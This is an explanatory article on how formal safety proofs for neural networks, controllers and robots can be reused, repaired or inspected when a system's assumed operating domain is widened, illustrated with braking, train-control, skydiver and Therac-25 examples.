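# Reusing and repairing formal proofs when a system's assumed operating domain is widened

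## What a formal guarantee assumes, and what widening changes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a program, a neural network or a robot's controller, behaves as its specification requires. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases that were run, a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, often infinitely many, but none outside them. Using a verified system under conditions that the assumptions exclude, such as wet roads or a wider range of sensor readings, therefore requires a new proof, which can be written from scratch or draw on the old one. Proof reuse means using the results or by-products of an old proof to establish a new statement. Proof repair means editing a proof that no longer checks after a change until it checks again.

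A guarantee is a proved statement of the form "if assumption A holds, system S has property G". The operating domain is the set of inputs, states and environment behaviours that the guarantee covers, and widening replaces that set with a larger one. This weakens the assumption, which makes the statement stronger and usually harder to prove. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) write the guarantee for a network f as the statement that f(x) lies in the safe set D_out for every input x in the set D_in. Widening adds a set of inputs, Δ_in, that the old proof does not cover, although the network may well behave safely on them too.

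### Where the assumptions sit

In Cheng and Yan's formula, the assumption is written explicitly as a range of inputs. Other assumptions are harder to find, including some about the state in which a system starts. The project behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), publishes a list of its proofs' assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof begins once the kernel is loaded correctly in memory and is in a consistent, minimal starting state. The proof therefore doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code that a kernel programmer would usually count as part of the kernel.

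Safety proofs for robots need assumptions about disturbances and about what others do. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved several safety properties for one family of controllers, with more assumptions for the more demanding properties. For stationary obstacles, they proved that the robot never collides. For moving obstacles, they assumed a top speed and proved "passive safety", which means that any collision happens while the robot is standing still. A robot with passive safety can still stop where an approaching vehicle cannot avoid it. To rule that out, they also had to assume a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the other party. They also modelled errors in the robot's sensors and actuators, within fixed limits.

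The list of hazards is the easiest assumption to overlook. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) examine a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on a certain ARM processor cannot leak information to one another. The underlying model includes registers and memory but no clock, so the proof does not cover an attacker who measures how long operations take. In models of this kind, a memory cell also changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks break that assumption on real hardware, although the theorem remains true of the model.

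Murray and van Oorschot compare such assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. They say the benefit of a proof is that a security evaluator can set aside thousands of lines of code and concentrate on whether the assumptions match reality, which no proof settles. Mitsch and colleagues make the same point about robots and propose a runtime monitor that checks during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

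### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals, whose feasibility critics dispute, that base a guarantee on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is the mathematical description of the environment that the guarantee assumes, and it contains most of assumption A. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable and corresponds to property G. The paper uses "verifier" for anything that assesses the system against the specification, not only a program that proves a property or searches for a counterexample. In its example of a self-driving car, the world model covers the rest of the vehicle, the other road users and how they behave, the layout of the surroundings, the time of day and the weather. Runtime monitors check the car's "operational design domain",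 the driving industry's term for the conditions a system is meant to handle. When those conditions fail, a backup system takes over, with a smaller set of safety rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Extending such a design to wet roads means rewriting part of the world model and re-examining every result that relied on the old part.

### What the proof consists of

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice in verification research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for network verifiers. Each run starts from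 a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit, and ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The organisers award 10 points for a correct verdict and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

The ReLUs make verification difficult. If a verifier can establish that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU is linear over that range and easy to handle. If the input can have either sign, the ReLU is "unstable" and creates two cases, and the cases multiply across the network. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that computing the exact range of outputs is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Verifiers therefore start with rough bounds, enclosing each unstable ReLU between straight lines. If the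 bounds are too loose to prove the property, verifiers turn to branch and bound. As *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, treats its active and inactive cases as separate problems, tightens the bounds in each, and keeps splitting until it has settled every case.

Widening the input range can give the verifier more unstable units to handle. Suppose a ReLU receives x + 1, and the verified inputs x run from −1 to 1. The value of x + 1 is never negative, so the verifier doesn't need to split the ReLU into cases. If the range is widened to start at −1.5, x + 1 can fall to −0.5, and the ReLU becomes unstable.

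Network size also matters. The ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, one of the competition's regular benchmarks, have five inputs and 13,000 parameters each. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters, though some of its properties concern a change to a single pixel. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

When a system acts over time, each action changes the state from which the next one starts, so a proof about a single pass from input to output is not enough. Proofs about such systems usually rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A barrier certificate expresses an invariant as a function on states whose sign separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses a discrete-time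 version, in which the function must be low on every starting state and high on every unsafe state, and no step may raise its value from below a threshold to above it, whatever the disturbance. For continuous time, *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) instead requires the function to be decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. The states on the safe side then include every state the system can reach, and usually others, as *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024) shows.

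Suppose a system's state is a single number x. At each step the controller halves x, and a disturbance then adds or subtracts at most 1. The system starts with x between −1 and 1, and every state with |x| ≥ 3 is unsafe. Let B(x) = |x| − 2, which is negative on all starting states and positive on all unsafe ones. If |x| ≤ 2, then after one step |x| is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2, so B never rises above zero. This proves without simulation that the system stays safe however long it runs.

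The remaining kind of proof is written by people or AI systems in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). A small trusted program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) checks the proof step by step. This approach can be used for any property a person can state precisely, including properties far beyond what automatic verifiers can handle, but somebody has to find the argument. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Coq, originally had about 35,000 lines. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that 87% of them were specifications and proofs. The effort made the compiler more reliable. A testing tool that found 79 bugs in one widely used C compiler and 202 in another found none in CompCert's verified parts.

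### Four changes to tell apart

People speak of "new conditions" when they mean quite different things. The system with the single number x makes the differences visible.

| Change | Part of "if A, then S has G" that changes | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger set of inputs or starting states | A | The system starts within 2 of zero instead of 1 | The old certificate still works |
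| More varied environment behaviour | A | The disturbance reaches 1.2 instead of 1 | The old certificate fails, since a state at 2 can move to 2.2; a threshold of 2.4 works |
| New hazard in the old domain | G | States from a distance of 1.8 outward now count as unsafe | The guarantee is false, since the system can go from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 |
| Retrained system | S | The controller multiplies x by 0.6 instead of 0.5 | The old certificate fails; a threshold of 2.5 works |

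Only the changes to A are widening in the strict sense. A new hazard adds an outcome to avoid but leaves the operating domain unchanged. The table also shows two different situations in which an old proof stops checking. Under the stronger disturbance, the system is still safe and only the proof needs work, whereas with the new hazard no proof exists and the engineers have to change the controller.

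Widening the domain often leads to retraining, partly because a neural network learns from examples of its old domain, and nothing in that training ensures good behaviour outside it. Cheng and Yan drew on experience of this in automated driving, where a monitor flags an input unlike anything in the verified set, and developers enlarge the set and then fine-tune the network. Fine-tuning typically changes the parameters very little, but the result must still be verified as a different network. Cheng and Yan therefore pose two separate problems, one for an unchanged network on a larger input set and one for a modified network, and they expect developers to face repeated rounds of enlargement and fine-tuning.

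Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the same sequence at full scale. Waymo's robotaxis already drove in rain, fog and sandstorms. The company collected tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy regions and used them to train its software to distinguish snow, slush and ice from normal road surface. Validation through road driving, closed-course trials and simulation came next, followed by service under rules about the local conditions in which the cars may operate. Waymo did not use a formal proof, so the account is evidence about the order of the work but not about how much effort a proof would take. If there had been a proof of the earlier software, both the domain it assumed and the system it described would have changed at once.

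### What it costs to keep a guarantee

Computing time is the most visible burden. The competition allows at most six hours in total for all the runs in a benchmark, and many verification problems would need far longer. For systems that act over time, the computing time needed depends heavily on the system's structure. Alavi and colleagues point out that methods treating the system as a black box can need exponentially more samples as the number of state variables grows. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables by working with monotone systems, in which raising a state or an input never lowers the state that follows. If widening the domain removes such a structure, the second proof may take much more computing time than the first.

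Writing formal proofs takes expert labour. The first correctness proofs for an operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years, according to Ringer and colleagues, and by 2014 the specifications and proofs filled 480,000 lines. In projects of that size, a change can break proofs that seem unrelated to it. The results also take effort to understand. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week understanding seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs too, so these figures are a better guide to the amount of work than to what it costs today.

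A developer can also accept a weaker guarantee in the wider domain. Dalrymple and colleagues rank assurance on a scale that runs from no quantitative guarantee, through various forms of testing and then a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, to a proof short enough for people to read. Someone with a proof for dry roads might settle for a probability bound, or for tests, on wet ones. Even with a correct proof, the guarantee is weaker if the world model is less accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 37% after a thousand steps. A world model that describes rain less accurately than sunshine therefore gives a weaker guarantee for rainy days.

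The last drawback is more cautious behaviour. Waymo's cars adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect poor grip. Similarly, Murray and van Oorschot found that developers of verified software had restricted what a system could do, or where customers could deploy it, to keep the proof's assumptions true. Accepting more caution can avoid some of the other drawbacks, since a lower speed limit on wet roads may be enough to bring a car back within what an existing proof covers. Contracts, which divide a guarantee among components, can reduce how much of the proof a change affects.

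Robotaxi services widen their domains in small steps. Within a week in October 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa had brought Waymo's service to 14 cities, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported the further expansion. The central question is whether a formally verified AI system could grow in the same way, with effort proportional to what is new in each step, or whether each step would require proving everything again.

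## Which old results remain valid in a wider domain

A guarantee proved for one operating domain also holds for any narrower one, with no new proof. If a network's output is safe for every input in a set D′, it is safe for every input in any subset D. The converse fails because D′ may contain inputs outside D, and one unsafe output among them would make the wider claim false. The same reasoning applies to systems that act over time, with whole runs in place of inputs. Reducing the set of starting states or restricting what the environment can do can only remove possible runs, so the original proof still covers those that remain. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, use a general form of this rule as an axiom, in which whatever always holds for one system also holds for any system with fewer behaviours.

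A counterexample found in a domain D remains valid when D is widened, because the unsafe input is still in the domain, whereas a proof over D carries over to narrower domains. Engineers use both facts to find how far an input can vary before a network's decision changes. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which the verifier tries one distance at a time. A proof that the decision stays the same within that distance also covers every smaller distance, and a counterexample also rules out every larger one. The paper's learned conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has found impossible, carry over only to narrower queries.

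The old theorem remains true when the domain is widened. For example, a correct proof about a car on dry roads is still correct when the car starts driving in the rain, but it no longer covers everything the car does. How much work it takes to cover the new conditions depends mainly on whether the property concerns single inputs or behaviour over time.

### Properties of single inputs

If neither the network nor its safety requirement changes, a proof that every input in the old domain D is safe remains valid, and only the added set Δ needs checking (Cheng and Yan call these sets D_in and Δ_in). Together, the old proof and a proof that every input in Δ is safe establish safety for the wider domain. Combining them requires only the old proof's conclusion, not its contents, so the two proofs can come from different tools.

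Verifiers use the same rule to divide up a single hard problem. Elsaleh and colleagues ran a verifier on 680 queries from the training of a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking system. The verifier first tried the whole input region for five seconds. If that failed, it cut the region in half along its longest side and tried each half with more time. It settled 189 queries without cutting, and an ordinary version of the verifier settled 489 of the other 491 by cutting, within 20 minutes each.

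The region added by widening a domain may not be a box, which is the simplest input region for a verifier. A box gives each input a lower and an upper limit. If a network has two inputs that each run from −1 to 1, and the developer widens both ranges to −1.1 to 1.1, the added region is a square frame. It can be divided into four boxes, with two full-height strips at the left and right and two shorter strips at the top and bottom. With n inputs, the same method gives up to 2n boxes, two for each input. *Multidimensional Included and Excluded Sums* (2021) uses this division to speed up calculations on large arrays of numbers.

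When the domain grows on every side, covering the added region takes at least 2n boxes, because a box that contained points just outside two different faces of the old box would also contain part of the old box. If only one limit moves, such as the top speed, one extra box is enough.

The volume of the addition grows much faster than the number of boxes. Lengthening every side by 10% multiplies the volume by 1.1ⁿ:

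| Inputs | Boxes in the addition | Volume of the new domain (old = 1) | Share covered by the old proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.21 | 83% |
| 5 | 10 | 1.61 | 62% |
| 20 | 40 | 6.73 | 15% |
| 50 | 100 | 117 | 0.9% |

The old proof still covers most of the new domain for a network with five inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu, but almost none of it for a network with 50. In the 50-input case, the two largest of the 100 boxes covering the rest of the new domain each have more than five times the volume of the old domain, although they are only a twentieth as thick in one direction. A developer may then prefer a single query on the whole enlarged box, which repeats the old work but avoids 100 separate runs.

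The volume of the added region is only a rough guide to the work of verification, which depends largely on how many ReLUs are unstable. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that a smaller input set leaves fewer of them unstable. But a thin slab is small in only one direction and as wide as before in all the others, so it may leave nearly as many ReLUs unstable as the full box does. A very large addition can be easy to verify if it leaves none unstable.

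### Behaviour over time

For a system that acts over time, a safety proof under the old conditions and another under the new ones do not combine into a safety proof for the wider domain. For example, a car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b, with no reaction delay, travels v²/(2b) before it stops. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 25 metres on a dry road, where the brakes achieve 8 m/s², and 50 metres on a wet road, where they achieve 4 m/s². A controller that brakes while the gap to a stationary obstacle is still at least v²/16 is therefore safe on dry roads, and one that brakes while the gap is at least v²/8 is safe on wet ones.

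Suppose the car is on a dry road, 25 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. It brakes fully, as the dry-road controller requires, but after 10 metres the road becomes wet. Each metre of braking lowers the square of the speed by 2b, which is 16 on the dry road and 8 on the wet road. The first 10 metres bring it down from 400 to 240 and the remaining 15 metres bring it down to 120, so the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s. This happens even though the car started inside the old domain and its controller worked correctly. The wet-road proof doesn't cover this case either, because the car reaches the wet stretch at about 15.5 m/s with 15 metres left, and the proof requires a gap of 30 metres at that speed.

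The rule for single inputs would still work if the developer applied it to whole runs. But widening adds every run that mixes dry and wet conditions, as well as those that are wet throughout. If a drive has ten stretches and each can be dry or wet, there are 1,024 possible drives, and the two separate proofs cover only the all-dry drive and the all-wet one.

The remedy is a single invariant that braking preserves on both surfaces. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, and take the wet-road condition v² ≤ 8d. Each metre of braking on a wet road reduces both sides by 8. On a dry road it reduces the left side by 16 and the right side by 8, so the condition still holds there and on any mixture of the two surfaces. The dry-road condition, v² ≤ 16d, can fail on a wet road, because each metre of braking reduces the right side by 16 and the left by only 8. Once the invariant is fixed, a verifier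 can again check the old and new surfaces separately, because it checks single steps. The difficulty is finding an invariant that both kinds of step preserve.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) study a closely related problem, which they call safe handover, in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. They work with shields, programs that monitor a controller and override any action that could lead to danger. Their robot detects stationary obstacles only within sensor range, so the safety requirement changes as it moves. The current shield may then leave the robot in a state that the next shield does not cover.

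Their solution is to treat everything beyond the robot's sensor range as unsafe. The robot can then always stay within the area it has observed, and it switches to a new shield only when that shield covers its current state. A car built on the same principle would treat the point where the road is no longer known to be dry as an obstacle. With 10 metres of known dry road left, it could travel at no more than about 12.6 m/s. The car would be safe, but it would slow down before every stretch of road it had not yet assessed.

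### Leaving a quantity as a symbol

The dry-road and wet-road calculations differ only in one number, so one proof can cover both. Let b be any positive deceleration that the brakes always meet or exceed. Each metre of braking lowers v² by at least 2b and lowers 2bd by exactly 2b. If v² ≤ 2bd when braking begins, the inequality therefore holds until the car stops, and at d = 0 it gives v = 0. Because this argument works for any such b, the developer can extend the guarantee to wet roads by replacing 8 with 4, without a new proof. Since b is a minimum, the result with b = 4 also covers roads that are partly dry and partly wet.

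The controller must still change its behaviour. At 20 m/s it must keep a gap of 50 metres instead of 25, and at 30 m/s a gap of 112.5 metres instead of 56.25. If the program reads the braking rate as a setting, the developer can make this change without editing the code or the proof. If the old rate of 8 m/s² is built into the program, the car remains unsafe in the rain even if the theorem is general.

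*European Train Control System* (Platzer and Quesel, 2009) gives a published example. It verifies a protocol in which a track-side computer permits each train to travel up to a certain point and sets a speed that the train must not exceed beyond it. The proof leaves the braking power b, the maximum acceleration and the reaction time as symbols. Its central condition is that the square of the train's speed, minus the square of the permitted speed, is at most 2b times the remaining distance. If the permitted speed is zero, this is the car's condition. Platzer and Quesel also proved that the condition is exact, meaning that a train that violates it cannot keep within its permission even by braking fully.

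Reaction time makes the formula less obvious. If the train accelerates at up to A and can take a time ε to react, it must start braking earlier by a distance of

(A/b + 1) · (Aε²/2 + εv).

For the car's maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and reaction time of half a second, the extra distance needed at 20 m/s is about 12.8 metres on a dry road and 15.4 on a wet one. The braking rate affects both the basic stopping distance and this extra distance. Doubling the old total for wet roads would therefore make the gap larger than necessary, while doubling only the basic stopping distance would make it too small. Substituting the wet-road braking rate into the symbolic formula avoids both errors.

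Platzer and Quesel state that their result applies to every concrete version of the protocol they modelled, but it does not cover effects that the model lacks. To allow for wind and friction, they let the actual acceleration differ from the commanded one by a bounded, constantly varying amount. If u is the most by which this disturbance can weaken the brakes, the new central condition is the old one with the braking power b replaced by b − u. They still had to prove it again, because the equations of motion no longer had a solution they could write down in advance. Their theorem prover, KeYmaera, had proved the original safety theorem in 250 seconds without human help. The version with disturbances took 390 seconds and five human interventions.

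Leaving quantities as symbols also makes proofs harder to compute, because a proof of this kind ends in inequalities between real numbers and each symbol adds a variable to them. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014) note in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* that the time needed to decide such inequalities grows hyper-exponentially with the number of variables, and that models with tens or even hundreds of variables are not unusual. In the train study, the number of variables also affected computing time more than the number of proof steps did. It therefore makes sense to keep symbols only for the few quantities that are likely to change, such as road grip, and to give the others fixed values.

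### Proving a wide domain and releasing it in portions

A guarantee proved for one domain also holds for any narrower domain, so a developer could prove it for the widest domain it hopes to serve and then open that domain one portion at a time, without a new proof for each release. The proof would already cover conditions that change during a drive, and the developer could time each release using other evidence, such as how well the world model matches the roads of a particular city. This works only if the system stays unchanged, because a proof about the original network does not cover a retrained one.

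The main drawback is that a controller designed for the worst conditions in the wide domain is too cautious in better ones, for example keeping wet-road gaps on dry roads. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, using simulated trains that had to reach a station quickly on tracks of unknown slope. In one setting, trains whose shield used fixed worst-case limits averaged a score of 5.8. When the shield could tighten its limits using measurements made along the way, the score rose to 9.1. Trains without a shield scored 10.0 but crashed about 100 times per training run, whereas the shielded ones never crashed. In another task, a robot that had to find a bridge at night never learned to cross it with fixed limits.

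Both kinds of shield rest on the same proof, which leaves the limits as symbols, so a system that can measure its conditions during operation can avoid much of the caution. The guarantee becomes probabilistic because the measurements are noisy. In these train runs, the designers accepted a failure probability of one in ten million per journey. New information may only enlarge the set of states that count as safe.

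A car's safe set based on dry-road braking would need to shrink on a wet stretch. Feng and colleagues handle changing slopes by assuming from the start a worst possible slope and a limit on how quickly the slope can change along the track. A similar limit on changes in road grip would be of little use for the car, because grip can change within a metre. The car would have to keep wet-road gaps wherever wet patches might appear, or detect the patches early enough to slow down.

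The strategy fails if the property is false anywhere in the wide domain, because there is then no wide theorem from which to release portions, even if the system is safe in almost every other condition. In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 200 metres to stop when the brakes achieve 1 m/s², and two kilometres when they achieve 0.1 m/s². With no grip at all, no gap is long enough. The train proof has a similar limit, since it requires the braking power b to exceed the disturbance u.

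The developer must next find out how far to shrink the domain. A counterexample is a poor guide because, as Platzer and Quesel point out, it consists of specific numbers from one failure, which are hard to turn into a general limit on the parameters. Some tools compute such limits directly. *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) describes a method that derives the parameter constraints under which a given safety property holds, for systems that switch between simple modes of motion.

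A verifier may also fail to prove a property that is true throughout the wider domain. If the property concerns single inputs, it is still guaranteed on every piece of the domain where the verifier proved it, and the developer can release those pieces and continue with the rest. If the property concerns behaviour over time, a proved piece is useful only if the system cannot leave it for an unproved one. The developer therefore needs an invariant for the smaller domain, which the attempt at the wider one may not have produced.

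Preparing a separate shield for every possible set of safety requirements can be impractical, since 20 requirements would need more than a million shields. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per requirement and combine the relevant ones while the robot is moving. The combined shield first keeps only the actions that all the individual shields allow. It then removes any action that could lead to a state with no allowed action left, a problem that would not show up in any individual shield. Preparation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield from scratch at each step was up to five times slower.

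The developer can prove in advance only what it thought to include in the model. No value of b covers an obstacle that moves towards the car, for example. Covering one would need a new variable for the obstacle's speed and, as with the disturbances in the train study, a new proof.

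## Finding how much widening an existing proof already allows

A proof often covers more than its theorem states. In the earlier example, where a controller halves a number x at each step and a disturbance then changes it by at most 1, the certificate for starting states within 1 of zero also worked for those within 2. The system itself tolerates even more. If |x| is below 3, it is below 2.5 after one step, so the system stays safe from any starting state that is not already unsafe. The disturbance could also grow to 1.5, because half of a number below 3, plus 1.5, is still below 3. Researchers have automated both inspecting a finished proof and calculating what a fixed controller tolerates.

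### Assumptions that the proof never used

Leaving a quantity as a symbol helps only if the developer foresaw that it might change, but inspecting a proof can show that it already allows widening nobody planned for. Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer describe a systematic way to inspect proofs in *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that control physical motion, and a sequent calculus is a set of rules for building a proof as a tree. The theorem is at the root, each rule replaces a statement with simpler ones, and the branches end in elementary facts, usually inequalities between real numbers.

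The method labels each of the theorem's smallest parts, or atoms, such as an inequality, an assignment or a differential equation. The labels stay with the atoms as the proof breaks the theorem down. At the end of each branch, the analysis gives each atom one of three verdicts. "Keep" means the atom must stay as it is, "generalise" means a different bound chosen by the user would also work, and "remove" means the step does not need the atom. The analysis then carries the verdicts back towards the root. Where two branches meet, it takes the stricter verdict, so it proposes removing an assumption only if no branch needed it. If a step works because the same formula appears in two places, the analysis joins their labels, and the two must change together. Conditions that the proof introduces, such as parts of a loop invariant, have temporary labels, which the analysis discards because those conditions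 are not part of the theorem.

The worked example is a skydiver who must not land faster than a set speed. At short intervals, a program either lets the skydiver keep falling or opens the parachute. It may leave the parachute closed only if the height exceeds 100 and the skydiver would still be slower than √(g/r) after another interval of free fall. This is the speed at which a skydiver with an open parachute eventually settles, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the open parachute's drag coefficient.

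The proof's main invariant is that the skydiver always falls more slowly than the settling speed. While the parachute is closed, the speed test ensures this for the next interval. Once it is open, drag keeps the speed below that limit. Neither argument depends on height, so the analysis identifies the requirement that height exceed 100 as removable. The guarantee also covers a program that leaves the parachute closed at lower heights, as long as the speed test still holds.

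Dotzel and colleagues proved that the calculus is sound and complete. Soundness means that a developer can apply any combination of the proposed changes and the altered theorem will still have a proof, whereas some testing methods try only one change to a model at a time. Completeness means that the calculus can analyse every theorem that has a proof in differential dynamic logic. The analysis can still miss some of the available widening, because "keep" is always a permissible verdict. In the parachute example, the model assumes that a closed parachute has no drag. One branch of the proof needs only that the drag is not negative, but the final verdict on the assumption is "keep". The theorem would still be true for any non-negative drag, because extra drag only slows the fall.

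The soundness theorem also assumes that the verdicts at the ends of the branches are correct, and Dotzel and colleagues left the method for reaching them to future implementations. Their own example contains an incorrect verdict, because it lists the speed test as removable along with the command that opens the parachute. Suppose that gravity is 10 m/s², the settling speed is 5 m/s and the landing limit is 6 m/s. Without the test and the command, a skydiver who starts almost at rest 20 metres above the ground falls freely and lands at 20 m/s. The proof uses the speed test in the arithmetic step that bounds the speed at the end of each interval. Developers should therefore run the altered theorem through a prover before relying on it.

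An assumption that one proof leaves unused may be essential to another. Consider a version with the same numbers, in which the program makes its choice every tenth of a second and the skydiver starts 1,000 metres up. If the program drops the speed test but keeps the height test, the skydiver falls very fast until about 100 metres. The open parachute then has ample distance to slow the fall to almost exactly 5 m/s, which is within the landing limit. A proof of this version would need the height test but not the speed test. The program can drop either test, but not both, so a developer who removed the assumptions left unused by each of the two proofs would end up with a false theorem.

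Automatic solvers can supply similar information. To prove that a property follows from a set of assumptions, a verifier typically uses a solver to search for values that satisfy the assumptions but violate the property. If no such values exist, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a contradictory subset of the constraints. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 10, a program outputs y = x + 1, and the property is that y is positive. The solver receives the constraints x ≥ 0, x ≤ 10, y = x + 1 and y ≤ 0. The core leaves out x ≤ 10, so the property holds for every x ≥ 0.

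A core shows which constraints the solver needed, but not how far each could be loosened. In this example it includes x ≥ 0, although x > −1 would be enough. A core also covers only a single query, whereas the usage-aware calculus combines information from a whole proof, including its loops and differential equations. Like a list of unused assumptions, a core is not unique, and it may contain more constraints than necessary unless the solver takes extra time to minimise it.

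A long list of unused assumptions can indicate a flawed model rather than room to widen the domain. Suppose a car's model allows motion only while the distance to an obstacle is at least zero. The distance can then never become negative in the model, so the proof of safety needs nothing about the brakes. An analysis would report the braking rule as removable, although the guarantee is vacuous. Dotzel and colleagues designed their calculus partly to expose such flaws. Contradictory assumptions also make a guarantee vacuous, since anything follows from them. This case is easy to recognise from a core, because the core can consist of assumptions alone, without the negated property.

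### Environments that a fixed controller tolerates

Inspecting a proof shows only how much widening that particular argument allows. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates directly which environments a controller can handle. Each environment has a finite number of states, and each transition between states is labelled with an action. A deviation is a set of extra transitions added to the environment. It is robust if the unchanged controller still satisfies the safety property in the enlarged environment.

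A guarantee that holds in one domain also holds in any narrower one, so only added transitions matter, and every subset of a robust deviation is also robust. It is therefore enough to list the maximal robust deviations, which are those to which no transition can be added safely. This list is the controller's safety envelope. The developer can also supply a constraint that rules out physically impossible deviations.

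The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw led to overdoses and several deaths. In the model, a nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses "enter", waits for the message "beam ready" and then presses "b" to fire. The safety property requires a part called the flattener to be in place whenever the machine fires an X-ray beam. The machine is safe if the nurse follows this sequence, and the envelope shows that the machine is also safe if the nurse presses "enter" repeatedly.

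The Therac-25 does not tolerate a nurse selecting electrons, pressing the "up" key and then switching to X-rays, because the beam can fire before the flattener has rotated into place. The older Therac-20 tolerates this correction because its hardware blocks the beam until the flattener is ready. Meira-Góes and colleagues made the Therac-25 as robust as the Therac-20 by changing its software to ignore all keys between the "beam ready" message and the end of the rotation. All three designs would have passed ordinary verification against the prescribed sequence.

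The basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Add every possible transition between the environment's states, and combine the result with the controller and the safety property. The combined model contains every violation that any deviation could cause.
2. Find the states of the combined model from which the original transitions alone cannot lead to a violation.
3. Choose a subset of these states and forbid the added transitions that leave it. The original transitions must remain, so first drop any state from which they would lead out of the subset.
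4. Delete the forbidden transitions from the environment wherever they occur. The added transitions that remain form a robust deviation.
5. Repeat this for every subset, and discard any deviation that is contained in a larger one.

The number of subsets can grow exponentially with the size of the models. For a pump that lets patients control their own pain medication, the theoretical bound is 2³⁴⁶⁵. Meira-Góes and colleagues therefore added a shortcut that skips redundant subsets without losing any results. On a laptop, this version took 0.4 to 4.9 seconds per example, and 1.9 seconds for the pump. Without the shortcut, every example except a small illustrative one exceeded the five-minute limit. These models are small, with 4 to 11 states in each environment and 105 in the largest controller.

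Some systems had little or no room for widening. The pump did not tolerate being unplugged unexpectedly, and a model of London's Oyster fare system tolerated no deviation. A developer who learns this early knows that any widening will require a design change.

### Why there may be no single widest domain

Calculating the acceptable environments is an older idea. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer noted in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002) that verifiers usually check a component against all possible environments, although it only has to work in some. They showed how to construct the component's weakest assumption, which an environment satisfies if and only if the component is safe in it.

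Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) describe the construction in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. It first combines the component with its safety property, marks the violations and hides all actions that the environment cannot observe. It then marks every state from which the component could reach a violation that the environment cannot prevent. Next, it groups the states that the same observable actions can lead to, and marks any group that contains a marked state. Deleting the marked groups leaves a description of all action sequences that are certain to keep the component safe. Sequences that the component would never take part in remain unrestricted.

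A component has only one weakest assumption, but a controller can have several maximal robust deviations. A weakest assumption describes whole sequences of actions. Each sequence is safe or unsafe regardless of which others are possible, so merging two safe sets of sequences always gives another safe set. A deviation consists of individual transitions, and if two safe deviations are merged, the environment may be able to combine their transitions into an unsafe sequence.

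Meira-Góes and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that starts in state 1 and, under its controller, can only move to state 2. The safety property allows at most two moves. Leaving out transitions that the controller blocks anyway, there are three maximal deviations:

| Transitions added to 1→2 | Longest possible run |
|---|---|
| 1→3 and 2→3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1→3 and 3→2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3→1, 3→2 and 3→3 | 1, 2 (nothing leads to state 3) |

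Each row is safe, but combining the first two would let the system alternate between states 2 and 3 forever, so the developer has to choose one.

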